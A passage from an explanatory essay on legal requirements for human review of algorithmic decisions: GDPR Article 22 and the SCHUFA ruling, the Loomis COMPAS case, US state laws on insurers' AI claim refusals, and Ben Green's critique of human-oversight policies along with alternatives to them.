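Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

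The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee sign whatever the software proposes. The EU's highest court partly closed it in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

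In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, could deny making a decision and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

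The SCHUFA ruling does not define "strongly". Allegheny's staff closed about a third of the reports labelled as mandatory investigations, so it is unclear whether a European agency with a similar record would count as drawing strongly on its score. A regulator also cannot judge the quality of review from how often staff follow a tool. The ruling helps people find out how a company scored them, but it does not make anyone's review more careful.

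### Warnings on a sentencing score

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis*, concerned a prison sentence rather than bail. Eric Loomis objected that the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) upheld the sentence but required every report containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings. These tell the judge that:

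- the company keeps its method secret
- the score describes groups, not individuals
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders as high-risk too often
- nobody has checked its accuracy on people in Wisconsin
- its designers did not make it for sentencing.

Judges must also give reasons other than the score that independently support the sentence. They can't use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

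The warnings are the same for every defendant, so they give the judge a reason to doubt all scores but no way to tell which ones are wrong. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues was more useful because it marked particular recommendations as doubtful. The duty to give independent reasons should help more than the warnings, but a judge can work out those reasons after seeing the score. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but people are bad at judging how much advice has influenced them.

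The ruling is also hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to decide whether to imprison an offender. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS, and objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made it.

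### Insurers and the clinician's signature

California has one of the most detailed laws on insurers' use of AI, in force since 1 January 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the particular medical issue can do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must explain a refusal in writing and give the treating doctor the responsible clinician's name and direct telephone number. It must also review the software's performance periodically, and state officials can inspect the software.

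A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files would break this law, but a regulator would have to find out. The law sets deadlines, normally five business days, or 72 hours if waiting would endanger the patient, but no minimum time for a review. An insurer with too few clinicians might therefore meet the deadlines by rushing the reviews.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed with laws in 2025, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states that acted in 2026. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama were in force by October. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the one in Illinois takes effect a year later.

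Nebraska and Iowa forbid insurers to use AI as the "sole" basis for a refusal, so an insurer could comply even if its clinician added very little to the decision. Utah requires "independent medical judgment", according to the National Law Review (2026), and so does Arizona. That is a higher standard, but an inspector can't tell from a signature whether the clinician met it.

Maryland gives its regulator more information. Insurers there must report every quarter whether they used AI in decisions to refuse care, according to the American Medical Association. A 2026 law also lets the state's insurance commissioner investigate a significant rise in refusals. A rise helps the commissioner decide what to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the refusals are wrong.

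These laws face a political threat from an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025, which seeks to override most state regulation of AI (KFF Health News, *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*). The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but PYMNTS reports that it proposes suing states or restricting their federal funds. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

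State insurance laws generally don't cover Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules in effect since 2024 require those plans to judge each patient's circumstances rather than follow an algorithm's output for a whole population. A clinician must review refusals. RISE Health notes that CMS declined to add further AI safeguards in its 2026 rule. WISeR's contractors also need a clinician to sign each refusal.

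A separate federal rule, issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, deals with discrimination. Hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find clinical tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. This duty falls on the organisation rather than on whoever reviews a particular case.

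| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must they be competent? | Minimum time? | Proof that they catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applied) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Not stated | No | No |
| *Loomis* | A judge already decides | Must receive warnings | No | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, for refusals | Yes | No | No |
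| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for refusals | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1557 rule | No | Not applicable | No | No |

### Ben Green's argument

The most developed criticism of such rules comes from Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, without defining it precisely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

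1. These policies let a government use a tool with known faults on the condition that a person can correct it.
2. People can't reliably correct it. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and give too much weight to whatever the tool emphasises.
3. The tool's faults therefore go on harming people.
4. The promise of human review nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected.
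5. When something goes wrong, leaders and vendors can blame the employee who made the final decision.

Green concludes that governments should stop treating human review as enough to make a risky tool acceptable. An agency should first have to show that the tool should be used for the decision at all, and that its staff can oversee it.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. The experiments with doctors support it, as do the many judges whose overrides made decisions worse. Allegheny's screeners are evidence against it because, as Green acknowledges, they overrode many errors. The Dane County commissioner is also evidence against it, having made fewer needless bail decisions than the PSA would have.

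The premise is therefore true if "reliably" means catching nearly every error, but that standard is demanding. A reviewer who catches 60% of a tool's mistakes and rarely rejects good advice is still useful. Human review is worse than no review only when people's overrides do more harm than good, and this has to be tested separately for each tool and workplace.

The Allegheny case also suggests how lawmakers could improve these rules. Screeners there had the original records, time to read them, and authority to disagree. SB 1120 secures access to the records by requiring the clinician to consider the patient's history, and Article 14 secures the authority to disagree, but none of the rules secures time to read the records. Green's evidence could justify adding these conditions rather than giving up on human review.

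Green's fourth premise is plausible but hard to test. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, advertised the *Loomis* ruling in a piece titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", although the judges had approved the sentence partly because the score barely affected it. Green also cites Allegheny's claim that the AFST would cause few unintended harms because workers use their own discretion. But nobody has counted the tools that governments would have rejected if human review had not been available. Oregon dropped its screening algorithm even though people made the final decisions.

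Green also thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, are unjust even when the tool is accurate, and that effective human review would only make them harder to oppose. Whether he is right is a question of values, which trials of human review cannot settle.

### Who takes the blame

The fifth premise draws on work by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the company or agency behind the system.

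Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. The officers should have checked the match, but their leaders had given them a tool that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

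Naming the responsible clinician, as California does, gives clinicians a reason to check the file, because the patient's doctor may call to ask about it. But if the insurer allows them only a minute per case, naming them also makes them answerable for a workload they didn't choose. Holding the insurer responsible as well would avoid this, since the insurer can hire more clinicians.

Malpractice law can also affect whether doctors follow advice. Courts generally ask whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is therefore fairly safe, whether or not the tool recommends it, while one who gives an unusual treatment risks being held liable if the patient gets worse. Fear of being sued should push doctors to follow advice that matches common practice and reject advice that doesn't, even though a good tool could add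 most when its advice is unusual.

Records of what the software flagged could make the effect stronger. If a radiologist dismisses a spot that software marked on a mammogram and the woman turns out to have cancer, her lawyer can point to the mark. The lawyer has no such evidence if the software missed the tumour too. A cautious radiologist would therefore call back more women with marked scans, which adds false alarms, but would have no similar reason to search harder where the software found nothing. As tools become common, courts may also start to treat ignoring one as a departure from normal care. This is a prediction based on incentives, and courts may decide differently.

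### Alternatives to a required reviewer

Green would require agencies to test how people and the tool work together before using it. Developers would start with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who will use the tool, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which city departments need the council's permission.

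The main drawback of these tests is their size. Suppose staff working alone get 8% of cases wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%, researchers would need about 2,100 cases with known right answers, half of them decided with the tool. To detect a fall to 7%, they would need about 21,700, which is more than all the referrals Allegheny received in 2017. Small counties could not do this alone, though they could share the results of a larger trial. Another objection is that testing delays useful tools, while the existing way of deciding never had to pass a test.

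Publishing figures on how a tool performs in use is cheaper. Utah will require insurers to post their approval and refusal rates, and Washington requires annual reports on refusals in which AI played a part. Software can record overrides automatically, but finding out which were right requires audits or planted errors, which cost more. Managers might also press staff to override more often or less often to make the published rate look respectable.

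A right to reasons and an appeal costs little when few people use it, but low use also limits the protection it gives. It relies on people who have already been harmed to challenge the decision, and patients rarely appeal an insurer's refusal. It also catches errors in only one direction, because a patient can challenge a refusal but a young child can't challenge an agency's decision to close a report about their home.

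Staffing standards would directly address reviewers' lack of time. The reported figures for Cigna's PxDx system, which the company disputes, imply that its doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals over two months. At five minutes each, those refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the same period. An insurer facing that cost might approve more of the cheap claims automatically, which would be good for patients but could let through more improper payments. The main objection is that staff with more time may still not use it to check the tool, so a standard needs audits as well.

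The last option is to ban some uses, as several US jurisdictions have done with police facial recognition. Short of a ban, Green would rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm for decisions that need little discretion, and would keep an untrustworthy one out of decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless research showed that the tool helped them.

A ban takes less work to enforce than auditing thousands of reviews, but it gives up whatever good the tool does. In Allegheny County, the gap between Black and white families in investigations was narrower after the AFST was introduced than before. Green argues that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. The county could have tried to narrow the gap in other ways, though it would have needed evidence that those worked too.
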